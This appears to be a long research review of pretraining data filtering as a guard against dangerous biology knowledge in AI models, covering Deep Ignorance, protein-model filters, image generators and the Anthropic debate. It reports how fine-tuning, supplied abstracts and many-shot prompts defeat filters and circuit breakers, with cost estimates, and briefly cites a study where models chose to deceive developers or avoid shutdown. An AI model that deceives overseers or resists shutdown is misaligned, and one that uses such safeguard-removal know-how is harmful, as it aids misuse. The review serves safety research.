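O'Brien and colleagues tested how often three larger models could pick the right answers on WMDP from the answer options alone, without seeing the questions. The models chose correctly 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1% of the time. The team's own unfiltered model, which did see the questions, scored 52.8%. Memorization is unlikely to explain the three models' scores, because the best of them was trained on text from no later than December 2023, and WMDP came out in March 2024.

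All three models guessed the right answer to 405 of the questions. If they had chosen at random, they would all have been right on about 20. O'Brien and colleagues removed these 405 questions, which left 868 in the multiple-choice set.

They also made a set of fill-in questions, in which the model never sees the four options together. The testing program puts each possible answer after the question in turn and calculates how probable the model finds it:

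score(answer) = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the answer and each *p* is the probability the model gave to one of them. Dividing by *n* stops short answers from winning just because they have fewer terms to add up. The highest-scoring answer counts as the model's choice. O'Brien and colleagues left out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, and kept 1,076.

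Both repairs have weaknesses. A model that knows biology can sometimes spot the one true statement among four without reading the question, so the 405 discarded questions may have measured some real knowledge. The filtered models' scores suggest that they did. On those questions, the unfiltered model scored 73.3%, the model with the milder filter 56.8% and the one with the strict filter 49.1%. Those drops are larger than on the 868 remaining questions, and a biology filter should have little effect on a model's use of test-taking tricks.

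The fill-in questions are hard even for models that know the subject. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, answered 72% of the original questions correctly but only 46% of the fill-in ones. A model that scores close to chance on the fill-in set may therefore still know something about the subject.

### What the filtered models lost

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the unfiltered model and four filtered ones. Random guessing would score 25% on the two WMDP tests. The last column averages the scores on MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

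| Filter on web text | Filter on specialist text | WMDP, repaired multiple choice | WMDP, fill-in | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
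| Word list and classifier | Word list | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

On the fill-in questions, every filtered model scored about as well as random guessing. With 1,076 questions, chance alone can move a score two or three points in either direction, so the differences among the four models are not meaningful.

The multiple-choice result is weaker. The unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the filtered models 9 to 12, so filtering removed between a third and a half of the advantage. The rest could come from ordinary biology knowledge, which helps a model rule out wrong options, or from test-taking tricks that the repair missed, and these scores can't distinguish the two.

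The gap may also exist because the filter removed practice with exam questions. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the unfiltered model and the one with the milder filter on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after using the word list to remove biology from them. Both models gained about two points on the repaired questions, so the gap barely changed, and the filtered model evidently lacked facts rather than practice.

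### What they kept

The strict filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the milder one by 0.1. Scores on tests of physical common sense and of choosing a plausible continuation of a story barely changed. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing so much text did so little damage, and concluded in their project summary that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much.

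The model's general average rose by 1.8 points with the milder filter, but this is not a good reason to think that filtering made the model better. Nearly all of the gain came from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and LAMBADA scores were unstable. O'Brien and colleagues report 47.1% for the unfiltered model in one comparison and 51.9% in another. Practice on multiple-choice questions, which has little to do with the test, raised LAMBADA scores by 8 to 10 points.

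For the nearest harmless subject, they used MMLU's high-school and college biology questions. They left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap heavily with what they wanted to remove. This is reasonable as a test of accuracy, but it doesn't measure the loss of ordinary virology, which would matter to a vaccine researcher. Reporting the overlapping subjects as a third group, separate from the forget and retain groups, would be more informative because it would show how much dual-use knowledge the model had lost.

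The small losses may also reflect the size of the experiment. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studied models trained with so much computing power that good text was running short. Large models that trained for long enough learned more when low-quality text was included. Those experiments tested filters for quality, not danger, but the lesson about scale could apply to both. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model went through its collection only once, so the filtered models could easily replace lost text. A leading developer that has already used most of the good text it can find might see larger losses from the same filter.

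### Further training, supplied text and false facts

A model can score badly because it lacks knowledge or because something stops it from using what it knows. To tell which, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on the biology papers that accompany WMDP, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. An unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful text, returned to the level of the unprotected model after only a little of this training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores. These results are the study's best evidence that the filter prevented learning and did not just hide knowledge, although determined attackers could train for longer.

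A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write one multiple-choice question about each, hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who could read the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them.

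How much this matters depends on the user. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the right document hardly needs a model to repeat it. That is true when the document gives a short, clear answer, but a person may have a technical paper and not understand it, and chatbots are good at explaining such papers. Circuit breaking did make models fail on the questions even with the abstract supplied, so the researchers recommend combining it with filtering. The combination also did better than either method alone against attacks that put sample questions and answers in the prompt. But the safeguards failed in every model they tested when they fine-tuned it on biology papers and also supplied the abstracts.

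O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false facts, using biology papers that Claude had rewritten. In the subtle version, Claude swapped technical names and numbers for others that would look plausible to a non-expert. In the crude version, it replaced the important content with pieces of high-school cell biology. They mixed these papers into the last stage of pretraining, expecting the false facts to compete with any true ones an attacker added later.

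Training on the deliberately false papers didn't work. On one test, the models were slightly slower to learn biology from later fine-tuning, but the false papers often raised their WMDP scores. Text with wrong facts shouldn't teach right ones, so the researchers suspect that the papers made the models more familiar with the vocabulary and style of biology, and so better at guessing which option sounded right. They also think that rewriting each paper separately left the models with many unrelated errors and no consistent false belief. An earlier, smaller experiment at Anthropic did change what a model believed, so a more careful version might work better. The rise in scores is one more reason to distrust multiple-choice tests.

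### Why filtering toxic text gives different results

Experiments on toxic language point the other way. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that removing toxic text made a model less likely to produce such text but also worse at recognizing it. Two studies from 2025 found that models trained on less harmful text could behave worse.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of relatively clean web text, adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, as 0% to 25% of the total. Models trained on more 4chan text were generally more toxic at first, but they were also easier to correct. To correct a model, the researchers found the parts that respond most clearly to toxicity and shifted the activity of those parts away from it while the model wrote. On one toxicity test scored out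 of 100, a mild correction lowered the score of the model trained without 4chan posts from 41 to 36. It lowered the score of a model trained on 10% 4chan posts from 50 to 16, with almost no loss of general ability. The advantage began to shrink when the share of 4chan posts rose above 10%.

The proposed explanation is that a model trained on very little toxic text has no distinct internal representation of toxicity, so suppressing toxicity also damages unrelated ideas that overlap with it. Ordinary fine-tuning showed the same pattern, though the benefit ranged from large to slight depending on the method. Resistance to adversarial prompts is less certain. After a strong correction, these prompts succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the model trained with toxic text, but with 200 prompts that difference could be chance.

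*Safety Pretraining* tested a more realistic filter on models of 1.7 billion parameters. The team scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained a model only on text that scored 0. They fine-tuned it to refuse harmful requests, then again on school mathematics problems to see whether the refusals would last. Afterward it complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on all the text. Adding rewritten versions of the moderately harmful pages cut the rate to 33.6%. Adding conversations in which an assistant declines a request lowered it to 25.1%, and adding articles explaining why certain acts are wrong lowered it to 20.0%.

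O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of these models, one filtered and one not, in several ways. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. It was much easier to corrupt by filling the prompt with examples of harmful requests and compliant answers.

This led them to propose that filtering works on precise knowledge but not on conduct. A recipe for hollandaise appears in a small share of documents, and a model trained on none of them can't easily work out the quantities. But agreeing to help with a recipe takes no special knowledge. A model learns to be agreeable or rude from all kinds of ordinary text, so no filter could remove the source. The model also needs some familiarity with bad behavior for its developer to teach it to avoid that behavior.

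This would also explain why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as effective against only some unwanted abilities. Image generators fit this explanation less well. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), models trained only on images that a classifier had labeled safe still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time. Keeping only images that four separate judges all considered safe removed another 14.7% of the collection but lowered the rate only to 13.6%. Fine-tuning on entirely safe images afterward raised the rate for every model. One possible explanation is that unsafe images are often unusual combinations of ordinary things, which a model can assemble from harmless parts. If so, a model could also assemble a harmful method from steps that are each harmless.

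The clearest evidence against the hypothesis comes from *Alignment Pretraining*, which removed most discussion of AI from the training text of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. It then tested filtered and unfiltered models on scenarios with two possible actions, one of which served a bad goal such as deceiving the model's developers or avoiding shutdown. The unfiltered model chose the bad action 45% of the time and the filtered one 31%. On questions from a separate set of textbooks, the rate fell from 40% to 22%. Adding text again improved conduct more than filtering did. When synthetic stories about well-behaved AI systems made up about 1% of the training text, the rates were 9% and 6%.

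O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis can accommodate this result only if it is made vaguer. The filter may have removed information about how people expect AI systems to behave, which the model would otherwise have used to decide how to answer. In that case, some of a model's behavior depends on what it knows, and a developer couldn't always tell before filtering whether a problem was one of knowledge or of behavior.

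### What would refute the hypothesis

The claim about knowledge would be wrong if filtered models caught up as they grew, perhaps by working out the missing facts from related text. Rathi and Radford found the opposite in their small models, but a gap that narrowed steadily at larger sizes would be strong evidence against the claim.

Another test would be to fine-tune a filtered model on harmless material from a neighboring subject, such as an ordinary biology textbook. O'Brien and colleagues used Wikipedia text, which has little to do with virology. If the textbook restored most of the score lost to filtering, the model would have been close to the harmful knowledge even after filtering.

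The claim about conduct would be wrong if filtering alone, with no added examples, made models reliably less willing to help with harmful requests, and the improvement survived later fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* partly meets this condition, but it tests which of two actions a model chooses, not whether the model helps a person who wants to cause harm.

The two halves of the hypothesis rest on experiments that differ in too many ways to compare fairly. The biology models were four times as large as those in *Safety Pretraining*. The biology team removed a scientific topic and counted correct answers, while *Safety Pretraining* removed many kinds of offensive and dangerous text and counted harmful replies. A fairer test would start with the same collection of text and the same model size, remove equal amounts of text for each purpose, and measure both knowledge and behavior in every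 model.

The researchers would also have to decide beforehand which abilities count as knowledge, because if they chose the labels after seeing the results, they could make any result fit the hypothesis. Cyberattacks are a good test case. Knowing how a particular packaged attack works is precise knowledge. Noticing mistakes in unfamiliar code is neither factual knowledge nor a matter of conduct, and any model that programs well will learn to do it. The hypothesis predicts that a filter can remove knowledge of the packaged attack, but it makes no useful prediction about the ability to find mistakes, which may be more dangerous.

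### Small models and proxy questions

Even if the hypothesis holds, *Deep Ignorance* tested it under easy conditions. Its models are far smaller than those that worry governments. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active at a time. It trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, 43 times as much text as the *Deep Ignorance* models. The *Deep Ignorance* models were also weak for their size. The unfiltered one answered 53% of the original WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with 67% for OLMo 2 7B, an open model of about the same size. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering.

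O'Brien and colleagues worked with one scientific domain, in English, and did not fine-tune their models for conversation. They also point out that their attacks show only the least an attacker could achieve, since someone else may find a better one.

The biggest gap is between answering test questions and helping with practical work. A model could fail WMDP's questions and still help in a laboratory by reasoning well about a failed experiment that the user describes.

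Newer tests come closer to practical work. In ProtocolQA, the model must correct published laboratory protocols that have been altered to include a mistake or omit a step. In the Virology Capabilities Test, it must help with experiments that have gone wrong. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used both to check a coding model before release, along with a test of practical knowledge of working with dangerous human pathogens. On ProtocolQA, the model did no better than comparable open models. But this version had only 82 questions, all multiple choice, so it needs the same check for guessable answers as WMDP.

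The roughly 150 tasks in *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) come from changes that scientists made to published protocols during real experiments, not from invented mistakes. Tests of long, multi-step research projects also exist, but most cover computational biology, where the model can do everything on a computer. They provide little evidence of whether a model could guide a beginner through weeks of lab work.

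A good test of a filter would compare a model trained on filtered data with one trained on unfiltered data. If the filter worked as intended, the filtered model would do much worse at troubleshooting a failed virology experiment but almost as well at ordinary work such as copying a harmless gene. Small models can't provide this evidence, because both would fail nearly every task. The models have to be large enough for the unfiltered one to succeed, and few organizations can afford to pretrain a large model twice.

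Removable modules might allow a comparison that takes less compute, since a developer could test the same model with its virology module on and then off. That would measure what the module holds but would not detect knowledge that had leaked into the rest of the network. The developer would still need a smaller unfiltered or fully filtered model to check for leaks.

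## Check whether the lost knowledge can return

A model that fails a test of the filtered knowledge on release may pass it later. Anyone with the weights could train the model further on the kind of material that the filter removed, or connect it to a search engine and let it look up the details. The model might also work out the details from related knowledge that the filter left in.

Suppose a developer has kept every hollandaise recipe out of a model's training data. A user could still train the model on French cookbooks or let it search for a recipe. Without either, the model might still get close to a recipe, because it can learn from mayonnaise recipes that egg yolk can hold fat in suspension and from custard recipes that yolk curdles when it gets too hot.

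A filter's durability is the amount of data, computing and skill that people need to restore what it removed.

### Further training on the missing material

The fullest test of durability so far was done on protein language models. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford University, the biosecurity group SecureBio and elsewhere published it in October 2026 as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. These models process chains of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot's model processes tokens, and they learn by predicting amino acids hidden during training. They help biologists design useful proteins, but one that handles viruses well could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

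The researchers pretrained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. They compared models trained on unfiltered data with models trained on data filtered at four nested levels. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and any others that closely resembled them, 4.8% of the collection. The next removed only viral proteins, the third only proteins from viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the narrowest only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11%).

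Filtering made models of every size worse at guessing hidden amino acids in viral proteins. With the broadest filter, the 650-million-parameter model's error rose by 0.161 on viral proteins and changed by no more than 0.006 on others. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest, but the increase in error was only about 1.6 times as large.

The losses on viral proteins grew with model size. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and their score was the correlation between their rankings and laboratory measurements. From the smallest to the largest size, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models but by only 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, both kinds of model improved by about 0.23. But about three-quarters of the largest model's lost ability to guess hidden amino acids came from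 a single viral family, the one that unfiltered models predicted best.

The researchers then trained the filtered models further on the proteins they had withheld, until each matched its unfiltered counterpart. In the costliest case, the 3-billion-parameter model recovered after 12 to 20 hours on one high-end graphics chip, which would cost $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. On the same assumptions, the 650-million-parameter model cost about $15. It regained its performance on the most worrying pathogens with about a third of the computing that the slowest group of viral proteins required. The extra training made it slightly worse on non-viral proteins, by less than a tenth of the gap it had closed.

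The researchers conclude that the filter was moderately effective but not durable against someone with modest computing power and the right data. They trained each model only once and used a single design, so the exact trend with model size is uncertain. The finding that recovering the knowledge takes few resources is harder to dismiss, because they tried only one kind of attack and another may need even fewer.

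In an earlier test called BioRiskEval, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*) trained a filtered genetic model on close relatives of a virus species that was not in its original training data. After less than an hour of this training on one chip, the model could handle the new species. Training on more distant relatives helped far less.

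### Why prose may be harder to restore

Public databases hold protein sequences in a standard format, sorted by the virus they come from. Anyone who wants to reverse a protein filter can download almost exactly what it removed without knowing which sequences matter. The protein researchers left the cost of finding data out of their estimate for this reason, and they warn that this may not be reasonable for other kinds of data.

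Detailed descriptions of methods are scattered across papers, reports and web pages, and some of them are wrong. Finding them and judging whether they are correct takes expertise that a person seeking a chatbot's help probably lacks. This is O'Brien and colleagues' main reply to the objection that computing is cheap. They acknowledge that their tests did not use a large amount of further training in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run a little of it could run much more for very little money. But they expect good training data to be the bottleneck. They note that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to build, and suggest that an attacker's dataset could cost tens of thousands. Real weapons knowledge should be harder to assemble than the fairly harmless material in WMDP.

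The $200,000 is a loose guide to an attacker's costs, because Li and colleagues spent it on exam questions and an attacker needs training text. The biology collection that O'Brien and colleagues used for further training consists mostly of existing scientific papers. Restoring broad background knowledge may therefore cost much less than $200,000, while a reliable collection of detailed, real methods could cost more. O'Brien and colleagues say that the link between the effort put into such a dataset and the harm it enables is not well understood.

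In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They note that building some of their biology datasets probably required more expertise than a novice has. Even with that data, their model did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

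The protein researchers also estimated that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost under $100 if a suitable dataset is already available. They reasoned that one round of the further training that O'Brien and colleagues ran takes close to ten hours on a single chip, or about $50. The estimate is probably too low for a full reversal, because the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one after that training. But twenty times as much training would cost only about $1,000, so the cost of computing does not protect the filter.

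The skill needed to undo filtering may not protect a filtered model for long. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, when the missing data is public, filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them, and language models can help people remove such safeguards from specialized biology models. If an AI agent can manage the training run, the remaining obstacle is getting the data.

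### Does the effort grow with the model?

A filter would be more useful if larger models took more effort to restore. Three studies have measured this, and they disagree.

| Study | What the researchers removed | Largest model | Effort to restore it as models grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | Medical text, by token or document | 1.8 billion parameters | A smaller share of pretraining compute |
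| Glarou and Jaggi | Medical documents | 1.03 billion | Slightly less text: from 130,000 tokens to 100,000 |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medical tokens, blanked out | 1.03 billion | More text: from 160,000 tokens to 230,000 |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medical documents, with training against some of them | 1.03 billion | Much more text: from 390,000 tokens to 2.09 million |
| The protein study | Viral proteins | 3 billion | More computing, and a larger share of pretraining tokens |

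The studies disagree partly because they use different units. Rathi and Radford trained their larger models on more text, so the share needed for recovery can fall even if the amount doesn't. The protein researchers trained models of every size on the same number of tokens. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens, but each token takes roughly nine times as much computing in their largest model as in their smallest. Undoing the document filter in the largest model therefore took slightly less text than in the smallest, but about seven times as much computing.

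The protein researchers had expected larger models to recover the lost knowledge with less data, because larger models learn more from each example. Their larger models did learn faster, but filtering had also set them back further, so they needed more data to recover. In another subject, the faster learning could outweigh the larger setback.

Training against the removed documents was by far the most durable method in these studies. At 1.03 billion parameters, undoing it took 20 times as much text as undoing document filtering alone. But 2.09 million tokens is still only about twenty novels' worth, and the subject was medicine, on which good text is easy to find. Glarou and Jaggi also found that starting this training later in pretraining made it harder to undo. In the largest model they compared, starting at the beginning kept about 85% of the durability of a late start and did less harm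 to performance on biology.

O'Brien and colleagues' filter looks much stronger because 305 million tokens did not fully restore their models, but the two tests measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as restored once it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. A model can probably get partway there by picking up the papers' vocabulary and style, without learning many facts. O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers to questions. A developer should measure recovery with questions and practical tasks, because prediction error alone may make a filter look weaker than it is.

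A large compute slowdown doesn't guarantee that the knowledge will stay lost. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, blanking tokens caused more than 200 times the slowdown of dropping documents, but undoing the blanking took only about nine times as much text as undoing the document dropping.

All of these models are far smaller than a leading chatbot. The protein researchers think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but a rise from $15 to $79 is too short a trend to rely on. For removable modules, too, nobody knows how well the separation survives later training.

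### Looking the details up

Even if nobody retrains the model, a filter limits only the knowledge stored in it. Many models now work as agents that search the web, open several documents and combine what they find. The better a model is at this, the less it relies on stored knowledge and the less a filter achieves.

The available evidence mostly supports this argument. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant abstract in the prompt, their filtered models answered nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Wallace and colleagues trained their dangerous copy of gpt-oss-120b to use a web browser because earlier OpenAI work had shown that browsing substantially improves scores on tests of biological risk. The protein researchers suspect that filtering would also be less effective for protein models that look up related sequences as they run, though they didn't test any.

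O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right document hardly needs the model. That argument is weaker when the task is to read thirty papers and notice that two of them contradict each other, because the model then does most of the reading and comparing. Neither experiment settles how much this matters, since O'Brien and colleagues supplied the right passage in advance and Wallace and colleagues had no unfiltered version of their model for comparison. A better test would give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same search tool and the same long task.

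Looking things up also has limits that stored knowledge doesn't. A model can't find a method that nobody has published or that a website has taken down. The search engine's operator can see the model's searches, whereas a model that already knows the answer can give it offline. A developer that keeps the model's weights private can also use the classifier that filtered the training data to screen the pages the model retrieves.

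### Working the details out

A model might not need the missing text if the remaining text contains its parts. The image generators in *No Safe Dose*, published in May 2026, provide evidence for this. They still produced unsafe pictures 16.6% of the time when one automated judge had filtered the training images, and 13.6% of the time when the researchers had removed every image that any of four judges flagged. The rate was 26.4% when 9.6% of the training images were unsafe.

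Images that the filter missed are an unlikely explanation. In the collection behind the 16.6% figure, a majority of the other three judges called only 1.0% of the supposedly safe images unsafe. Judging by the rest of the experiment, those images might add three or four percentage points to the unsafe output, about as much as the stricter filter removed. The researchers think the model combines safe elements into unsafe pictures, as it could with a knife and a frightened face.

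The unsafe pictures appeared almost entirely in response to prompts written to elicit them. With ordinary prompts, every version of the model produced them about 1% of the time. Training a version with three times as many parameters made almost no difference. Fine-tuning on harmless data raised the rate of unsafe pictures most in the model trained on the cleanest data, from 16.6% to 25.3%.

Some of the unsafe output may have come from a component that was never filtered. The image generator used a text encoder, a model that turns the prompt into numbers, which other developers had trained on their own data. Replacing it with a safety-trained encoder lowered the rate of unsafe output from 16.6% to 9.6%. Removing the encoder's representation of unsafe content didn't help, so the researchers attribute most of the problem to the image generator. Still, a developer who filters its own data and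 then adds someone else's pretrained component may bring back what it removed.

Pictures are easier to piece together than methods, because an image of hollandaise only has to look like a yellow sauce, while a recipe fails if the heat or the quantities are wrong. There is a hint of this difference in the image results. Removing unsafe images had a clear effect on nudity and sexual content, which the researchers think depend on specific visual knowledge, but no clear effect on hateful or self-harm images, which they think depend more on context. Method detail is highly specific, so a filter should work better on it than on unsafe images in general.

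The protein study gives more direct evidence that general knowledge can replace part of what a filter removes. The researchers trained a filtered model further on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed. This closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model on one set of viral tests, and 33% on a separate set with proteins unlike those in the training material. The filtered model still trailed an unfiltered one that had received the same extra training.

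However, making the same models larger didn't restore the lost knowledge. With greater size, models trained without viral proteins improved on viral mutations only about a third as much as unfiltered models did. When the researchers excluded only some groups of viruses, performance fell mainly on those groups, which suggests that the models had learned each group largely from its own data. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to control a small amount of dangerous data and leave the rest open.

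A model can apparently learn most of a subject from half of the text about it, so a filter may have to remove more than half to make the lost knowledge hard to reconstruct. Besides filtering gpt-oss-120b's pretraining text for CBRN knowledge, OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability and had trained on the full datasets, and found no clear gap in biology. This is weak evidence because the two models also differed in other ways.

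Image and protein models don't reason in words, and the language models in the filtering experiments were small. A strong language model can test an idea against what it knows and correct itself over many steps, so it should be better at working out a missing method. The published experiments don't show how much better. A developer of such a model should have specialists try to lead it to the missing details using only questions, without a search tool or further training.

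### What a developer can claim

When *Deep Ignorance* came out, Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts" (University of Oxford, 2025). That claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because the model's scores rose during those attempts.

In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the organization's work on AI and biotechnology, says it is unclear whether developers will ever be able to build safeguards that resist tampering. Guerra recommends assuming that people can get around any single measure. But getting information from a model is only one small step toward a biological attack, because an attacker must also obtain materials, build and test the agent, and release it. A filter that adds some delay is therefore more useful where companies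 also screen orders for synthetic DNA and authorities watch for early signs of misuse.

The delay also depends on which other models are available. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards on 1.4% of biological models other than language models, and found that 46% of the models in its survey share their training data. Someone who wants an unfiltered protein model may download one that was never filtered. No matter how durable a filter is, it can't hinder an attacker more than switching to an equally capable unfiltered model would.

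A developer can honestly claim that filtering makes harmful knowledge slower and more expensive to obtain from its model, but it should say by how much, and report what data the testers had, what the computing cost, how much of the lost performance came back, and whether the model could search the web. For the protein filter, it would report that someone who already has the sequences can undo the filtering in less than a day for under $80. For the *Deep Ignorance* filter, it would report that ten hours on one chip restored part of the lost knowledge, and that the price of assembling better data is unknown.

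The protein researchers also set a good example in how they disclosed this. They published the resources needed to reverse their filter but kept back the models, the withheld proteins and the code for further training. Developers should repeat the test as chips get cheaper and research agents improve, because an open-weight model stays in circulation long after its durability figure is out of date.

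## Weigh the cost to usefulness and open information

Even a perfect filter would make a model less useful to people who mean no harm. A virologist, a poison-control nurse and a reporter checking a government's claim about a weapons program all need knowledge closely related to the details of harmful methods. A developer has to weigh that loss against the misuse the filter would prevent, and consider whether another safeguard would prevent as much misuse with less loss of usefulness.

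### Why Anthropic chose classifiers

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, argued against filtering in a post on X in early 2026. Wei acknowledged that if a model knew little about dangerous subjects, nobody would have to worry about jailbreaks or stolen weights, because the model couldn't help anyway. Anthropic had looked into filtering out information on chemical and biological weapons for this reason, but decided it wasn't the right fit.

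Removing only text directly related to such weapons had fairly small effects on the models' abilities. Wei expected this problem to grow as models do more research with tools and rely less on what they have learned. Anthropic had also tried filtering to address this, but didn't get enough assurance against misuse. Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved them, but only by removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would make the models much less useful for science. Anthropic wasn't sure the lower weapons risk would be worth that.

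Wei preferred Constitutional Classifiers, the models that screen what users send to Claude and what Claude writes back, because Anthropic can extend them to new threats and update them against new jailbreaks. Wei was open to filtering when few legitimate users would lose out, as with papers on how to keep AI systems under control.

Developers can adapt classifiers more quickly than pretraining filters. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic plans to reinforce its classifiers within days to weeks of discovering a new jailbreak, while a developer who discovers a gap in a pretraining filter usually has to wait for the next model. But a classifier uses computing power on every request. O'Brien and colleagues built and ran their filter once, using less than 1% of the computing power that training took.

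### Anthropic's own record

Wei's post was a change of tone from August 2025, when Chen and colleagues concluded that filtering could make Anthropic's models safer without making them less useful. But the two accounts are more compatible than they seem. The 2025 filter removed only a third of the model's small advantage over guessing. When Chen and colleagues made their filters too aggressive, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects Wei worried about.

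It is harder to tell whether Anthropic filtered the training data of Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. The company's documents don't establish that it did, though some online commenters say it filtered the data in the hope of keeping the model below the risk level that requires stronger protections. The model's system card reports "mixed performance on dangerous bioweapons-related knowledge". Outside experts found the model more accurate than its predecessors on some topics and still poor on others. A narrow filter could leave gaps like these, but so could ordinary unevenness in what a model learns. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model needed the stronger protections, so it applied them as a precaution. Its list of measures for preventing misuse included classifiers, monitoring, a bug bounty (payments to people who report jailbreaks), threat intelligence and access controls,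 but not filtered training data.

Later documents don't settle the matter either. The contents page of a risk report Anthropic published in February 2026 lists classifiers, monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has one sentence on removing illegal content, by "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". In the form's optional box for other information about data processing, Anthropic entered "Not applicable". Much weapons-related text is legal to publish, so Anthropic could have filled in the form this way whether it filtered that text heavily or not at all.

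The company's researchers have looked for a more selective method. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the work by Roland and colleagues on removable modules, calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A model with its module removed was about as resistant as a filtered model to recovering the missing knowledge through training on a small amount of harmful data. Anthropic has not used the modules in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. The post also says that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method, including filtering, to separate them.

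Anthropic's experience with cybersecurity is relevant to that problem. In its announcement of Opus 5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic says it "intentionally avoided" training the model on cyber tasks. Opus 5 improved at them anyway because it was more capable in general. According to Quartz (2026), it found flaws in 79.4% of one set of tests, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers to vetted partners. But it turned the flaws into working attacks in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. This was not a test of filtering, because Opus 5 may still have been trained on text about security. But the results suggest that broad skills such as noticing mistakes in code will return as models improve, while specialized skills such as building attacks lag behind.

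The gap also made Opus 5 more pleasant to use. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic made Opus 5's classifiers less restrictive than those on Fable 5, its stronger public model, and expected them to intervene about 85% less often. Wei counted lost usefulness as a drawback of filtering, but a filter that worked could offset some of that loss, because a model that can do less harm needs fewer interruptions.

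### O'Brien's reply

Kyle O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* work with Stephen Casper, replied to Wei in a personal capacity. O'Brien welcomed the post but thought it should not change anyone's mind for or against filtering without more evidence, since Wei had given no figures for how much dangerous ability each filter removed or how much neighboring knowledge was lost with it.

O'Brien also asked how good the filters were, since a simple word list and a pipeline with several stages can give very different results. Wei had also not explained whether Anthropic replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on nearby subjects, or trained the models further on safe material to repair any damage. In O'Brien's experience, replacing the flagged documents with more general biology made up for most of the loss of harmless knowledge. O'Brien asked whether Anthropic had tested its models with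 textbook questions or practical tasks, and whether it had run these experiments at all or extrapolated from simpler ones.

O'Brien conceded that it is hard to make simple filters precise, but thought too little research was public for anyone to know how precise a good filter could be. O'Brien also accepted that people can reasonably disagree about filtering training data for closed models, because those have other safeguards that open-weight models lack.

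### What the published evidence settles

O'Brien's last point is the best supported, because every safeguard Wei preferred runs on Anthropic's servers and would not protect a published model.

Wei is also right that tools weaken a filter, but nobody has published a measurement of how much they weaken it in long research tasks.

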